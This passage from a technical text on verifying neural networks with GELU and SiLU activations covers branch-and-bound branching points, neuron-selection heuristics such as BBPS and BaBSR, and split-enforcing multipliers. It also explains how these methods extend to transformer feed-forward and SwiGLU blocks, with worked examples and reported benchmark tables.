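| Activation minimum, −0.7518 | 1.21 | 0.55 | 1.64 |
| Zero | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Best point | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

On [−2, 2], the best place to split is zero, which is also the midpoint. On [−3, 1], splitting at the midpoint, −1, leaves the piece [−1, 1], which contains the whole bend and accounts for 0.68 of the total of 0.75. Splitting at zero is better, and the best point is about −0.27.

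GELU's minimum, at −0.7518, is a poor place to split [−2, 2]. The left piece has an area of only 0.013, but the right piece still has 1.195. Splitting the same interval at SiLU's minimum, at −1.2785, also works poorly, leaving a total area of 1.74, almost three times as much as splitting at zero.

The intervals in the table's last two columns, [−3, 1] and [−1, 3], are mirror images, so GELU is equally hard to relax on both, and the best split point moves from −0.27 to 0.27. GELU's minimum doesn't move, so splitting there works reasonably well on [−3, 1] but badly on [−1, 3].

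The clipping formula already gives GELU's exact range without a split. Cutting at the minimum gives the same range, because GELU is then monotone on each piece and its values at the ends are enough to compute it. The curvature, which determines the lines, has no special value at the minimum.

Splitting at zero works well when zero is near the centre of the interval. An interval such as [0.5, 3] can't be split there because it doesn't contain zero, and splitting [−3, 0.1] at zero would leave a left piece almost as wide as the original.

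### GenBaB's table of branching points

GenBaB, the branch-and-bound framework of Shi and colleagues, calculates the branching points in advance. For an interval [l, u] and a candidate p, it adds the relaxation areas of the two pieces:

P(l, u, p) = ∫ from l to p of (upper₁ − lower₁) dz + ∫ from p to u of (upper₂ − lower₂) dz

The first pair of lines encloses the activation on [l, p] and the second pair on [p, u], so both pairs change with p. The best branching point is the p that minimizes this sum. For activation functions with one input, GenBaB works as follows:

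1. Before verification, go through the intervals whose ends lie between −5 and 5, using a grid with steps of 0.01.
2. For each interval, try candidate branching points at steps of 0.01 and store the one with the smallest total area.
3. During verification, look up the stored interval closest to the actual [l, u] and use its branching point.
4. If the table gives no valid point, split at the midpoint.

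The grid has 1,001 values, which make about 500,000 intervals and 167 million combinations of an interval with a branching point inside it. The calculation took 82 seconds for the GELU model, 49 for the sigmoid and 112 for the sine function. The table needs about 4 megabytes and can be reused for any number of images, so the calculation time per image quickly becomes negligible.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the sine function on [−2, 3]. The midpoint is 0.50, but their optimized branching point is 1.52, close to the peak at π/2 ≈ 1.57, where the curve bends most. GELU does not bend most at its minimum, so a rule of splitting at peaks and troughs would suit sine but not GELU. A calculated table of branching points works for both without a special rule, and on the GELU networks it also leads to more proofs than splitting at midpoints.

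An imperfect table entry can't make a proof unsound. The two pieces [l, p] and [p, u] cover the whole interval for every p between l and u, and the verifier computes new lines for the actual pieces, not for the rounded ones in the table. A poor p only makes those lines looser. On [−3, 1], using −0.20 instead of the best point, −0.27, raises the total area only from 0.330 to 0.336, so an error of 0.01 is harmless here.

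The branching point must lie strictly inside the interval. Otherwise one subproblem is the same as the original, and the search makes no progress. The midpoint fallback is useful for an interval such as [6, 9], which lies entirely outside the grid.

The area is also only a proxy for the bound on the network's output, as it was when choosing lines. It weights every part of the interval equally, although an error may matter at only one value of z.

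### Using the current solution

Research on choosing branching points goes back further in global optimization. For the product of three variables, Speakman and Lee (2017), in *On branching-point selection for trilinear monomials in spatial branch-and-bound*, minimize the total volume of the relaxations after a split. This volume is the higher-dimensional counterpart of the area GenBaB uses. Speakman and Lee use volume because it corresponds to assuming that the solution is equally likely to be anywhere in the relaxation.

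The optimization software they survey mostly uses a different rule. It takes the variable's value ẑ at the solution of the current relaxation and mixes it with the midpoint:

p = a·ẑ + (1 − a)·(l + u)/2

The rule may also keep p away from the ends of the interval. By default, ANTIGONE used a weight of a = 0.75, BARON 0.70 and COUENNE 0.25, while SCIP used the value closest to ẑ in the middle 60 per cent of the interval. For ẑ = 0.6 on [−3, 1], these rules give 0.2, 0.12, −0.6 and 0.2 respectively. Speakman and Lee attribute the differences to the developers' intuition and tests. *Impact of domain reduction techniques in polynomial optimization* (2024) still describes the choice of branching point as neglected compared with the choice of branching variable.

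The point ẑ is worth considering because, after a split at p, the chords of both pieces meet the curve at p. If the current bound is too low because an upper chord is far above the curve at ẑ, splitting there removes that error. In the two-neuron network, the unavoidable error was at z₂ = 0, and the split at zero removed it.

GenBaB's table stores one split point for each interval, so it can't use ẑ. A rule that uses ẑ could split the same interval at different points in different subproblems, but someone would have to test whether this leads to more proofs for GELU networks.

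### Enforcing the split during bound propagation

If we only shorten the interval, the bound can be much too low. The new lines are valid only on their own piece, but the last step of bound propagation minimizes over the whole input region, including inputs that belong to the other subproblem.

Suppose the input is z itself, between −2 and 2, and the margin is h = GELU(z) + 0.3. After a split at zero, the least-area lower line on [0, 2] gives

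h ≥ 1.0833z + 0.0580

For z ≥ 0, the right-hand side is at least 0.0580, which proves the subproblem. But if the verifier minimizes over [−2, 2], it gets −2.11, at z = −2.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem for ReLU networks with Lagrange multipliers, numbers that add a constraint to the expression being minimized. Their multiplier β is unrelated to the β in Swish. Suppose the verifier has reached h ≥ A·z + C in a subproblem with z ≥ p. For any β ≥ 0, the term β(z − p) is never negative there, so subtracting it can only lower the right-hand side:

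h ≥ A·z + C − β(z − p) = (A − β)·z + C + βp

In the subproblem with z ≤ p, the verifier adds β(z − p) instead:

h ≥ (A + β)·z + C − βp

It then continues the backward substitution with the changed coefficient and constant. ReLU neurons always split at p = 0, so the constant βp is zero and does not appear in Wang and colleagues' formula. GenBaB uses the same method for its branching points, which can be nonzero.

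In the example, the bound becomes 0.0580 − 2·|1.0833 − β|. With β = 0 it is −2.11, with β = 1 it is −0.11, and with β = 1.0833 it reaches 0.0580. For the other piece, [−2, 0], the lower line gives h ≥ −0.0833z + 0.0580. Without a multiplier, the bound is −0.11, at z = 2. With β = 0.0833, it is also 0.0580, so both subproblems are proved. (A flat lower line would prove this property without a split, but the example shows the effect of the multiplier on its own.)

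For this one-neuron network, the verifier could restrict the input to [0, 2]. In a real network, z depends on many pixels and often on earlier neurons, so z ≥ p doesn't correspond to a range for each pixel.

Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can tune the multipliers and the bounding lines together by gradient steps and stop at any time. For a fixed β, the compute needed for bound propagation grows with network size just as it does without multipliers.

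The multipliers also reveal empty subproblems. Return to the network with z₁ = 2x and z₂ = x, and suppose one subproblem requires z₁ ≥ 1 and z₂ ≤ 0. No x satisfies both. With a multiplier β for the first constraint and 2β for the second, the added terms are

−β(2x − 1) + 2βx = β

The bound can therefore increase without limit, and the verifier discards the subproblem as soon as the bound is positive. Ordinary bound propagation cannot combine the two constraints and may keep splitting a subproblem that contains no inputs.

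Wang and colleagues tested the method on three ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. Their verifier timed out on 6, 3 and 0 per cent of the properties when using the weaker of its two rules for choosing neurons. Fast-and-Complete, an earlier verifier that propagates bounds without split constraints, timed out on 17, 9 and 1 per cent. The Fast-and-Complete figures come from its developers, so differences in hardware or other parts of the software may explain some of the gap.

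### Completeness and termination

Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these multipliers is complete for ReLU. After the verifier has split every undecided neuron, nothing remains to relax, and the best multipliers give the exact minimum. The proof doesn't apply to GELU or SiLU, because some relaxation error remains after any finite number of splits.

Splitting can still prove any property whose margin has a true minimum δ > 0. If the verifier splits every neuron's interval into pieces no wider than w, each neuron's error is at most a constant times w², and the later layers scale these errors by factors that depend on the weights. If the multipliers are good enough to enforce the splits, the total error is at most K·w² for some constant K. Once w is smaller than √(δ/K), every subproblem has a positive bound and the search can stop.

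If some input gives a negative margin, nearby inputs do too, because the network is continuous. Testing inputs on an ever finer grid will eventually find one. The difficult case is when the minimum margin is exactly zero. The property h > 0 is then false, but the lower bound may approach zero from below forever while the tests keep missing the input where h = 0.

It is not known whether another algorithm could settle every such case. Isac, Zohar and colleagues write in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) that they know of no complete algorithm for networks with smooth activation functions. They prove that deciding all queries about networks built from a set of functions that includes ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, which has been open since the 1950s. Tarski's problem is whether an algorithm can decide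 every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function.

One direction of their theorem extends easily to SiLU, though the theorem doesn't name SiLU or GELU. Since SiLU(z) = z·eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), a solution to Tarski's problem would also decide SiLU networks with rational weights. The same applies to the tanh version of GELU if its coefficients are rational, as they are in software. Exact GELU contains an integral, so this argument doesn't cover it directly.

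Allowing a small tolerance avoids the difficulty. *Verisig* (2018) shows that questions about the outputs of sigmoid networks become decidable if every constraint can be loosened by a chosen positive amount. Isac and colleagues cite a result that finding the output range to within a tolerance ε is NP-complete for networks whose activation functions have bounded slope, as GELU and SiLU do. In practice, a margin within 0.0001 of zero rarely matters to the user, so running time is a bigger obstacle than the theoretical gap.

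The number of subproblems can grow exponentially with the number of neurons split. In the argument above, halving δ makes the pieces narrower by a factor of √2, so n neurons need up to 2^(n/2) times as many subproblems. Splitting each of the 2,608 neurons in Kern and colleagues' MNIST network just once would create up to 2²⁶⁰⁸ subproblems, about 10⁷⁸⁵. In practice, a verifier can split only a few neurons along each path of the search.

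## Choosing which neuron to split across a whole network

A network with thousands of neurons has thousands of possible splits, and most of them barely change the bound on the output. A branching heuristic scores the neurons to decide which one to split next. GenBaB, the framework that the table of branching points comes from, has a heuristic that works for any activation function, and Shi and colleagues tested it on GELU networks.

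### The GenBaB loop

GenBaB works through a pool of open cases, each stored as a list of pre-activation intervals:

1. Bound the margin over the whole input region, with tuned lines. If the bound is positive, stop with a proof.
2. Otherwise, put the problem into the pool as the first open case.
3. Take a case from the pool, choose a neuron with the branching heuristic, and look up its branching point.
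4. Create two new cases. In each, shorten the chosen neuron's interval and add a multiplier that enforces the split.
5. Compute a new lower bound on the margin for each case.
6. Discard a case if its bound is positive, and otherwise return it to the pool.
7. Stop with a proof when the pool is empty, or without an answer when time runs out.

The software runs many cases at once on a graphics processor and keeps the rest in ordinary memory. The loop proves properties but doesn't look for counterexamples, so Shi and colleagues first ran an attack and removed the images on which it fooled the network.

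The order in which the verifier takes cases from the pool matters less than the choice of neuron. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the usual order for ReLU networks as first in, first out. If the property is true, the verifier has to close every case, so a different order saves no work. Order helps mainly when the property is false and one of the cases leads quickly to a counterexample.

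### What the verifier holds fixed

After a split, GenBaB reuses the intervals it first computed for all the other neurons. Each case therefore needs only one pass to bound the output, and Shi and colleagues report that this pass takes no more memory than an ordinary run of the network.

Keeping the old intervals after a split leaves looser lines around the activations of other neurons. Suppose two neurons receive z₁ = 2x and z₂ = x, with x between −1 and 1. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ must lie in [0, 1], where the best pair of lines around GELU encloses an area of 0.075. GenBaB keeps the old interval [−1, 1], where the area is 0.683, about nine times as large. The multiplier for z₁ ≥ 0 recovers some of the lost tightness because it brings the constraint into the output bound, but it can't change the lines for z₂.

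### Estimating the gain from a split

The most reliable way to choose a neuron would be to try every split and compute the resulting bounds. For a network with 2,000 hidden neurons, that would take up to 4,000 bound computations before each split. Shi and colleagues instead estimate the bounds with a heuristic called Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS).

BBPS relies on information from the first bound. To find a neuron's pre-activation interval, the verifier has already derived two linear functions of the image that enclose z:

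a·x + b ≤ z ≤ a′·x + b′  for every x in the region

GenBaB stores these functions. For a network with 2,000 hidden neurons and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, they have about 12 million coefficients, which take up 49 megabytes at four bytes each.

To score a neuron, BBPS calculates new lines for the two pieces of its interval. Because all other intervals are fixed, the coefficients between this neuron and the output don't change, and the verifier can reuse them. For each piece, this gives a bound on the margin of the form

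h ≥ A·z + C

where the other neurons in the layer keep their existing lines. The ordinary procedure would now work back through all the earlier layers. BBPS jumps directly to the image by replacing z with a stored function, the lower one if A is positive and the upper one if A is negative. The smallest value over the region is the estimate for that piece.

BaBSR is an older heuristic for ReLU networks, from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. Like BBPS, it estimates how a split would change the bound, but it stops one layer before the split neuron and drops the remaining linear terms. This leaves only the intercepts of the bounding lines and the network's biases. BaBSR is faster than BBPS, but its score doesn't depend on which image produces the worst margin.

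### A network where the two rules disagree

Let an image have two pixels, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = 2(x₁ − x₂)

h = 2.1 − GELU(z₁) − GELU(z₂)

The pre-activation intervals are [−1, 1] and [−2, 2]. The true minimum of h is 0.1455, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5. Both neurons need upper lines, and the best ones are the chords z₁/2 + 0.3413 and z₂/2 + 0.9545. Substituting them gives

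h ≥ 0.8042 − 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

The right-hand side has its minimum, −0.1958, at the same two pixel values, so the verifier has to split. At this image, z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2. Neuron 1's chord is 0.3413 above the curve at z₁ = 0, and neuron 2's chord meets the curve at z₂ = 2, so the whole error comes from neuron 1.

Splitting either neuron at zero replaces its chord with two chords through the origin, so the intercept disappears. BaBSR scores this as a gain of 0.3413 for neuron 1 and 0.9545 for neuron 2, and it chooses neuron 2. BBPS keeps the linear terms and gives these estimates:

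| Neuron split at zero | Estimate for z ≤ 0 | Estimate for z ≥ 0 | Smaller estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.1455 | 0.1455 | 0.1455 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.2587 | −0.1958 | −0.1958 |

The proof needs both pieces, so the verifier compares neurons by the smaller estimate, which makes neuron 1 the better choice. Splitting neuron 1 proves the property immediately. If the verifier splits neuron 2 first, it proves the property on one piece but makes no progress on the other, where it still has to split neuron 1, so it ends up with three cases instead of two. In a larger search, each wasted split can double the remaining work.

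The BBPS estimates are exact here because z₁ and z₂ are weighted sums of the pixels. In deeper layers, the stored functions only enclose z, so the estimates are less precise.

### Where the estimates fail

For ReLU, the intercept of the upper line is a reasonable guide to which neuron to split. The line is furthest above the curve at zero, where its height is the intercept, and one split removes the error completely. Shi and colleagues compared the heuristics on 1,000 CIFAR-10 instances for a convolutional ReLU network. BBPS verified 46.0 per cent and BaBSR 45.6 per cent. Adding a backup score that ranks neurons by this intercept raised both to 46.2 per cent.

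For GELU, the lower line's intercept can be zero even when the line fits the curve poorly. On [−2, 2], for example, the least-area lower line is z/2, which is far below the curve at both ends. After a split at zero, the least-area lower line on each piece has an intercept of −0.2420. A score based on intercepts would therefore make this split look harmful.

BBPS can make the same mistake for a different reason. Its published formula minimizes over the whole input region and leaves out the multiplier that enforces the split. In the earlier one-neuron example, h = GELU(z) + 0.3 on [−2, 2], the multipliers raise the bound for both pieces to 0.0580. Without them, the estimates are −0.11 and −2.11, and −2.11 is worse than the least-area line's bound of −0.70 before the split.

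The estimates don't affect soundness, because the verifier uses them only to rank neurons and then computes proper bounds for the split it chooses. A poor ranking slows verification, so the verifier may run out of time before it finds a proof.

### Results on GELU networks

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on three fully connected CIFAR-10 networks with GELU activations. A 4×100 network has four layers with 100 hidden neurons in each. They trained the networks on images altered by an attack, because otherwise even tiny changes usually fool a network and there is little to prove. Each pixel could change by 1/255, and each instance had a time limit of 300 seconds on one graphics card.

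The table shows the number of verified instances out of 100 for each network. Basic splitting uses a version of BaBSR extended to GELU and always splits at the midpoint of an interval.

| Method | 4×100 | 4×200 | 4×500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without splitting | 44 | 33 | 27 |
| Basic splitting | 64 | 54 | 39 |
| Splitting with BBPS | 74 | 59 | 36 |
| Full GenBaB, with BBPS and the table of branching points | 82 | 65 | 39 |

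Before the experiment, Shi and colleagues removed every instance that bound propagation could prove without tuning and every instance where an attack found a counterexample, then kept the first 100 of the rest. These numbers therefore measure success on fairly hard instances rather than on the whole test set. The result for the smallest network, for example, is 82 verified out of 100 such instances. Removing the easy instances lowers the percentage, but removing those with counterexamples raises it, because no sound method could prove them.

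The filter also selects different images for each network, so the fall from 82 to 39 reflects both network size and the remaining instances, and doesn't isolate the effect of width. Comparisons within a column don't have this problem.

Across the three networks, full GenBaB verifies 186 instances, compared with 104 without splitting. Basic splitting adds 53 of the 82 extra proofs, BBPS adds 12, and the table of branching points adds 17. Shi and colleagues did not test the table with BaBSR, so the last two numbers might have been different if they had added the table before BBPS.

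BBPS helps much more with some other activation functions than with GELU. Compared with basic splitting, it raises the number of verified instances from 9 to 56 on a 4×100 network with sine activations, and from 34 to 57 on a sigmoid network of the same size. The gain may be smaller for GELU because GELU resembles ReLU, so a rule designed for ReLU is less likely to lead to a poor choice of neuron.

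On the 4×500 network, basic splitting and full GenBaB both verify 39 instances. BBPS with midpoints verifies three fewer, and adding the table of branching points makes up the difference. A few instances close to the time limit could account for a gap of three, so it is weak evidence that BBPS is harmful on wide networks. Still, the advantage of the two refinements on smaller networks doesn't automatically carry over to this one.

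GenBaB also increased the number of verified instances on a ResNet, an image network with connections that skip layers, from 24 to 74. This was the largest gain for any GELU network in these experiments. The ResNet had two residual blocks and GELU activations, and Shi and colleagues trained it against changes of 2/255. They don't state how many instances they tested, so the percentage verified is unknown.

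### Why the gains fade

Splitting gives mixed results at larger perturbations. For the 4×100 GELU network, it raises the count from 39 to 65 at 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255.

One possible reason is that the search needs too many splits. Suppose the bound on the margin is −0.2 and each split raises it by 0.02 in both pieces. The verifier then needs about ten splits along every path, which produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. If each split raises the bound by only 0.01, the verifier needs twenty, and the number of cases grows to about a million. In a wider network, the total error may be spread over more neurons, so each split removes a smaller share. This fits GenBaB's gain falling from 38 proofs on the 4×100 network to 12 on the 4×500 network.

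Fixed intervals make the problem worse. A split in an early layer would normally narrow many intervals in later layers, but GenBaB keeps those intervals fixed, so it has to reduce the error of each later neuron with separate splits. If the initial intervals are very wide, much of the error remains even after many good splits.

Splitting added nothing for two MNIST networks, one with sigmoid and one with tanh activations. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose, possibly because the networks weren't trained for robustness. That explanation doesn't directly apply to the GELU networks, which were trained for robustness.

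Nor can the size of the perturbation alone explain the result at 8/255. On 4×100 networks with other activation functions, splitting still helped at that size:

| Activation | Without splitting, 8/255 | GenBaB, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 16 | 37 |
| Tanh | 11 | 19 |
| Sine | 2 | 22 |
| GELU | 34 | 35 |

GELU is the only one of the four whose output can grow without limit. The sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, so the horizontal lines at 0 and 1 enclose it on every interval. For GELU on [−a, a], the distance between the two bounding lines with the least area between them is a·(Φ(a) − ½), which is 0.95 for a = 2 and 4.0 for a = 8. Wide intervals in one layer can therefore cause much larger errors in the next.

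A single split still works well on a wide GELU interval. Splitting [−8, 8] at zero reduces the gap between GELU's upper and lower linear bounds from 4.0 to about 0.17, because GELU is almost straight on each side. If wide intervals make a network hard to verify, the reason is probably the number of neurons that need splitting, as in a ReLU network.

It is also possible that few provable instances remained for GELU at 8/255, in which case even a perfect verifier would have added little to the 34. The table for larger perturbations doesn't list how many instances remained after filtering or how many an attack could fool.

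Tighter lines might let GenBaB verify some of the instances it currently can't. Its lines come from α-CROWN's GELU relaxation, which started with looser lines than SLiR's and verified fewer instances in the experiments by Kern and colleagues. Shi and colleagues note that their splitting method doesn't depend on a particular relaxation, and both tools build on the auto_LiRPA library, so combining them looks feasible. Kern and colleagues report no results with splitting, and the two sets of experiments use different networks and instances, so the existing results don't show how much a combination would help.

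### Splitting sigmoid networks before GenBaB

VeriNet, Henriksen and Lomuscio's 2020 verifier for networks with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, already split neurons with smooth activation functions. It keeps one linear function for each neuron, based on the lower lines of the earlier layers, and a separate table of errors. Each entry records how much one neuron could change a later value if that neuron followed its upper line instead of its lower one.

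VeriNet uses these errors to score a neuron's impact on the output. For neuron n, let E_c be its entry for the correct class and E_t its entry for a rival class t. If T is the set of rivals that the verifier hasn't yet ruled out, the score is

s(n) = |T|·|min(E_c, 0)| + Σ over t in T of max(E_t, 0)

The score includes the factor |T| because a higher lower bound for the correct class helps against every remaining rival. It uses the largest error anywhere on the neuron's interval, without checking whether that error occurs at the worst image. In the two-neuron example, the largest errors are 0.3413 and 0.9545, so this score would also choose neuron 2.

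VeriNet's rule for where to split suits the sigmoid better than GELU. It splits an S-shaped activation at the input where the output is halfway between its values at the ends of the input interval. For GELU on [−2, 2], that point would be about 1.10, and splitting there would leave more than three times as much relaxation area as splitting at zero.

Henriksen and Lomuscio also compare VeriNet with Neurify, an earlier ReLU verifier that splits all the neurons in one layer before it moves to the next. On fully connected MNIST networks, VeriNet was about ten times faster for most of the true properties that needed splitting. The two programs differ in other ways too, so VeriNet's method of choosing neurons may not account for the whole speed-up.

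Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, instead use counterexample-guided abstraction refinement for sigmoid networks. Their verifier starts with two lines around each sigmoid and searches for a counterexample in this simplified network. If the counterexample it finds doesn't hold in the real network, the verifier tightens the bounds around the sigmoid and searches again. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the method, gives a theorem that each refinement of a sound simplified network is also sound.

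Such a verifier refines the network where its current bounds have failed, while BBPS predicts where a split would help. Wu and colleagues tested the benefit of refinement by increasing the strength of a distortion, such as shear or fog, in steps of 0.02. They recorded the largest strength that each method could prove safe within 20 minutes. They conclude that refinement makes reasoning about sigmoids more precise than using only the two initial lines.

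Shi and colleagues compare both methods with GenBaB on sigmoid networks for MNIST. The table shows how many instances each method verified out of 100 images. The figures for Wu and colleagues are their own reported results.

| Method | 6×100 | 6×200 | 9×100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 65 | 81 | 56 |
| Wu and colleagues | 65 | 75 | 96 |
| α,β-CROWN without splitting | 62 | 81 | 62 |
| GenBaB | 71 | 83 | 62 |
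| Attack found nothing | 93 | 99 | 92 |

An attack on the 9×100 network found counterexamples for eight of the 100 images, so a sound verifier can prove at most 92. If both groups used the same network and images, at least four of the 96 reported proofs are false. Shi and colleagues also question this result. A proof that a method is sound doesn't rule out errors in the software or the experiment, which is a good reason to run attacks alongside a verifier.

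### Splitting the input instead

A verifier can also split the range of an input, such as one pixel, instead of a neuron. It then recomputes every interval for each smaller input region. The new limits apply directly to the inputs, so the verifier needs no multiplier. The method works without a table of branching points for GELU, SiLU or any other activation function.

Splitting an input is attractive for networks with few inputs. In the network with z₁ = 2x and z₂ = x, splitting x at zero halves both pre-activation intervals at once. The verifier doesn't have to identify which neuron causes the error.

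With more inputs, splitting one of them may not tighten the bound enough to complete the proof. In the two-pixel example, splitting x₁ at zero shrinks neuron 1's interval from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 1] in the half with x₁ ≥ 0, and the bound there rises from −0.1958 to −0.0321. The bound is still negative, so the verifier must also split x₂ in that half, which raises the smallest bound to 0.0498 and completes the proof. This proof needs two splits and three cases, while splitting neuron 1 takes one split and two cases.

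The difference between splitting inputs and splitting neurons grows quickly with the size of the image. Splitting every input once produces 2ᵈ cases for d inputs, which is 32 for five inputs but about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Splitting only a few pixels barely narrows the intervals, because a single pixel usually has little effect on any one neuron, but splitting a neuron restricts a weighted sum of many pixels at once.

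In 2020, Henriksen and Lomuscio described symbolic interval propagation with neuron splitting as the best-performing technique for high-dimensional inputs. They based this judgement on ReLU networks. For GELU and SiLU networks, the number of cases also favours neuron splitting on images, but finding where it stops being the better choice would require a direct comparison on the same networks.

### Newer branching methods

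Research on branching heuristics has continued, but mostly for ReLU. *Learning to Split* trains a splitting rule by reinforcement learning. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses failed counterexamples to choose which ReLU neuron to split. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) adapts BaBSR's scores to properties that compare a network's behaviour on two inputs, and it branches on the difference between a neuron's values for those inputs.

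*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that spends more time on each choice. It builds on Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), the standard heuristic for ReLU in α,β-CROWN, which uses BaBSR to shortlist neurons and then computes the bounds that each split would give. Lookahead branching also tries a second split after each candidate. Because this takes longer, Davis and colleagues use it only for the first five rounds of the search and then return to FSB.

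Their score rewards splits that help in both pieces. If S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of the two pieces, they combine them as

S⁺·S⁻ / (S⁺ + S⁻ + 1)

For the gains in the two-neuron example, this formula gives 0.07 for neuron 1 and zero for neuron 2, because splitting neuron 2 produces no gain in one of the pieces.

In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved two more instances than FSB across six sets of ReLU benchmarks. On instances that needed branch and bound, the average speed-up was 15 to 24 per cent. The gain was larger in Marabou, a verifier based on constraint solving, where the number of instances solved on one benchmark rose from 30 to 47.

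A verifier could simulate splits of GELU neurons at GenBaB's branching points and compare the resulting bounds, which would also account for the multipliers that BBPS leaves out. Marabou's version would need a new score, because its current one counts how many ReLU neurons become permanently on or off after a split, and GELU neurons have no such states.

GenBaB appears to be the only branching method with published results on GELU networks, and no branching method appears to have published results on SiLU networks. GenBaB's code can split SiLU networks in principle, because it supports products and sigmoids. However, α,β-CROWN treats SiLU as the product of z and σ(z), and under GenBaB's rule, splitting z would not update the interval for σ(z). After splitting [−2, 2] at zero, the verifier would still use the interval [0.12, 0.88] for σ(z) in the case z ≥ 0, although σ(z) is at least 0.5 there.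 Relaxing SiLU as a single function would avoid this loss of precision.

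## How far the methods reach towards transformers

A transformer processes a sequence of positions, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. It alternates between attention layers, which mix information between positions, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately and contain the GELU or SiLU neurons. GenBaB's GELU results come from fully connected networks and a ResNet. These networks have no attention, so the results cover only part of what a transformer computes.

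### Vision transformers with ReLU

Shi and colleagues also tested GenBaB on four small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, but these use ReLU instead of GELU. They used the same perturbation, time limit and filtering as in their main GELU experiments.

The table shows how many of the remaining instances each method verified. A head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel.

| Network | Instances | No splitting | Splitting only ReLU | Full GenBaB |
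|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

DeepT, an earlier verifier built for transformers, verified at most one instance per network. Attention loosens the bounds because it multiplies and divides values that all depend on the input, and normalisation can loosen them further by adding another division. GenBaB still verified 242 of the 300 instances, so proofs are possible at this size even with attention.

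The results are much weaker evidence about GELU. Splitting adds 220 proofs in total, and splitting only the ReLU neurons adds 213. GELU neurons, unlike ReLU neurons, still have some error after every split. A GELU version might still keep much of the gain, because one split at zero removes most of the relaxation area on an interval such as [−2, 2]. Testing this would require the same transformers with GELU in place of ReLU.

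### A feed-forward block with GELU

Leaving out normalisation, a feed-forward block turns the vector x at one position into

y = x + W₂·GELU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ usually produces a longer vector, GELU acts on each entry of that vector, and W₂ brings the result back to the original length. The added x is a skip connection. Bound propagation handles this block without any new technique.

The skip connection makes it important to keep the lines. Take a block with one input x between −1 and 1, one hidden neuron z = 2x, and an output weight of −1:

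y = x − GELU(2x)

On [−2, 2], GELU lies between z/2 and z/2 + 0.9545. Substituting the upper line gives y ≥ x − x − 0.9545 = −0.9545, and substituting the lower line gives y ≤ 0. Both bounds are exact. If the verifier combined the separate ranges of x and GELU instead, it would get [−2.9545, 1.1700], more than four times as wide.

The difficulty is scale. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 feed-forward blocks with 3,072 GELU neurons each. A ten-word prompt, counting one position per word, therefore involves 368,640 GELU neurons, nearly 70 times as many neurons as the CIFAR-10 network that Kern and colleagues tested. GenBaB's branching heuristic would also use a lot of memory, because it stores linear functions for every neuron. With 768 inputs at each of the ten positions, these functions have up to 5.7 billion coefficients in total, or about 23 gigabytes.

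Small errors also add up within a block. Suppose each of the block's 3,072 GELU neurons has a pre-activation interval about 0.32 wide around zero, so that its upper and lower bounding lines are about 0.01 apart. If the output weights have size 0.02, the bounds on one entry of y can be 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.61 apart. This gap then widens the intervals in the next block.

### SwiGLU multiplies the looseness

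LLaMA and many later language models use a feed-forward block called SwiGLU. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the same input, z and v, and outputs

SiLU(z)·v

SiLU never falls below −0.2785, but its product with the second factor, v, has no lower limit because v can be any size and either sign. If the bound on SiLU is too low by e, the bound on the product can be too low by e·|v|.

To keep the bounds linear, the verifier can relax this product in the same way as z·σ(z). Write s for SiLU(z), and suppose s lies in [s₁, s₂] and v in [v₁, v₂]. The two lower bounds are then

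s·v ≥ v₁s + s₁v − s₁v₁

and

s·v ≥ v₂s + s₂v − s₂v₂

The verifier mixes them in tunable proportions and then replaces s with a linear bound on SiLU. Looseness in the SiLU bounds therefore affects the result twice, through the range [s₁, s₂] and through the linear bound.

Suppose z lies in [−2, 2], v lies independently in [1, 3], and the margin is

h = SiLU(z)·v + 1

The true minimum is 1 − 3 × 0.2785 = 0.1646, so the property holds. The table shows the lower bound on h that the verifier gets from the first product inequality under different bounds for SiLU.

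| SiLU's lower limit s₁ | SiLU's lower line | Lower bound on h |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2785, exact | flat, −0.2785 | 0.1646 |
| −0.2785, exact | least-area, z/2 | −0.5569 |
| −1.2848, from decomposition | −0.0908z − 1.1032 | −2.8544 |

Tuning can turn the least-area line into the flat one and complete the proof. It can't complete the proof with the decomposition, because the decomposition's lower lines are at most −0.7616 at z = 0, so the bound on h is at most 1 − 3 × 0.7616 = −1.2848. In the last row, an error of 1.0063 in SiLU's lower limit becomes an error of 3.019 in the margin.

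In a real block, z and v aren't independent, and the product relaxation loses part of their dependence too. In the extreme case z = v = x, the unit computes x²·σ(x), which is never negative. For x in [−2, 2], however, the best mixture of the two inequalities, with the chord as SiLU's upper line, gives a lower bound of only −2.05.

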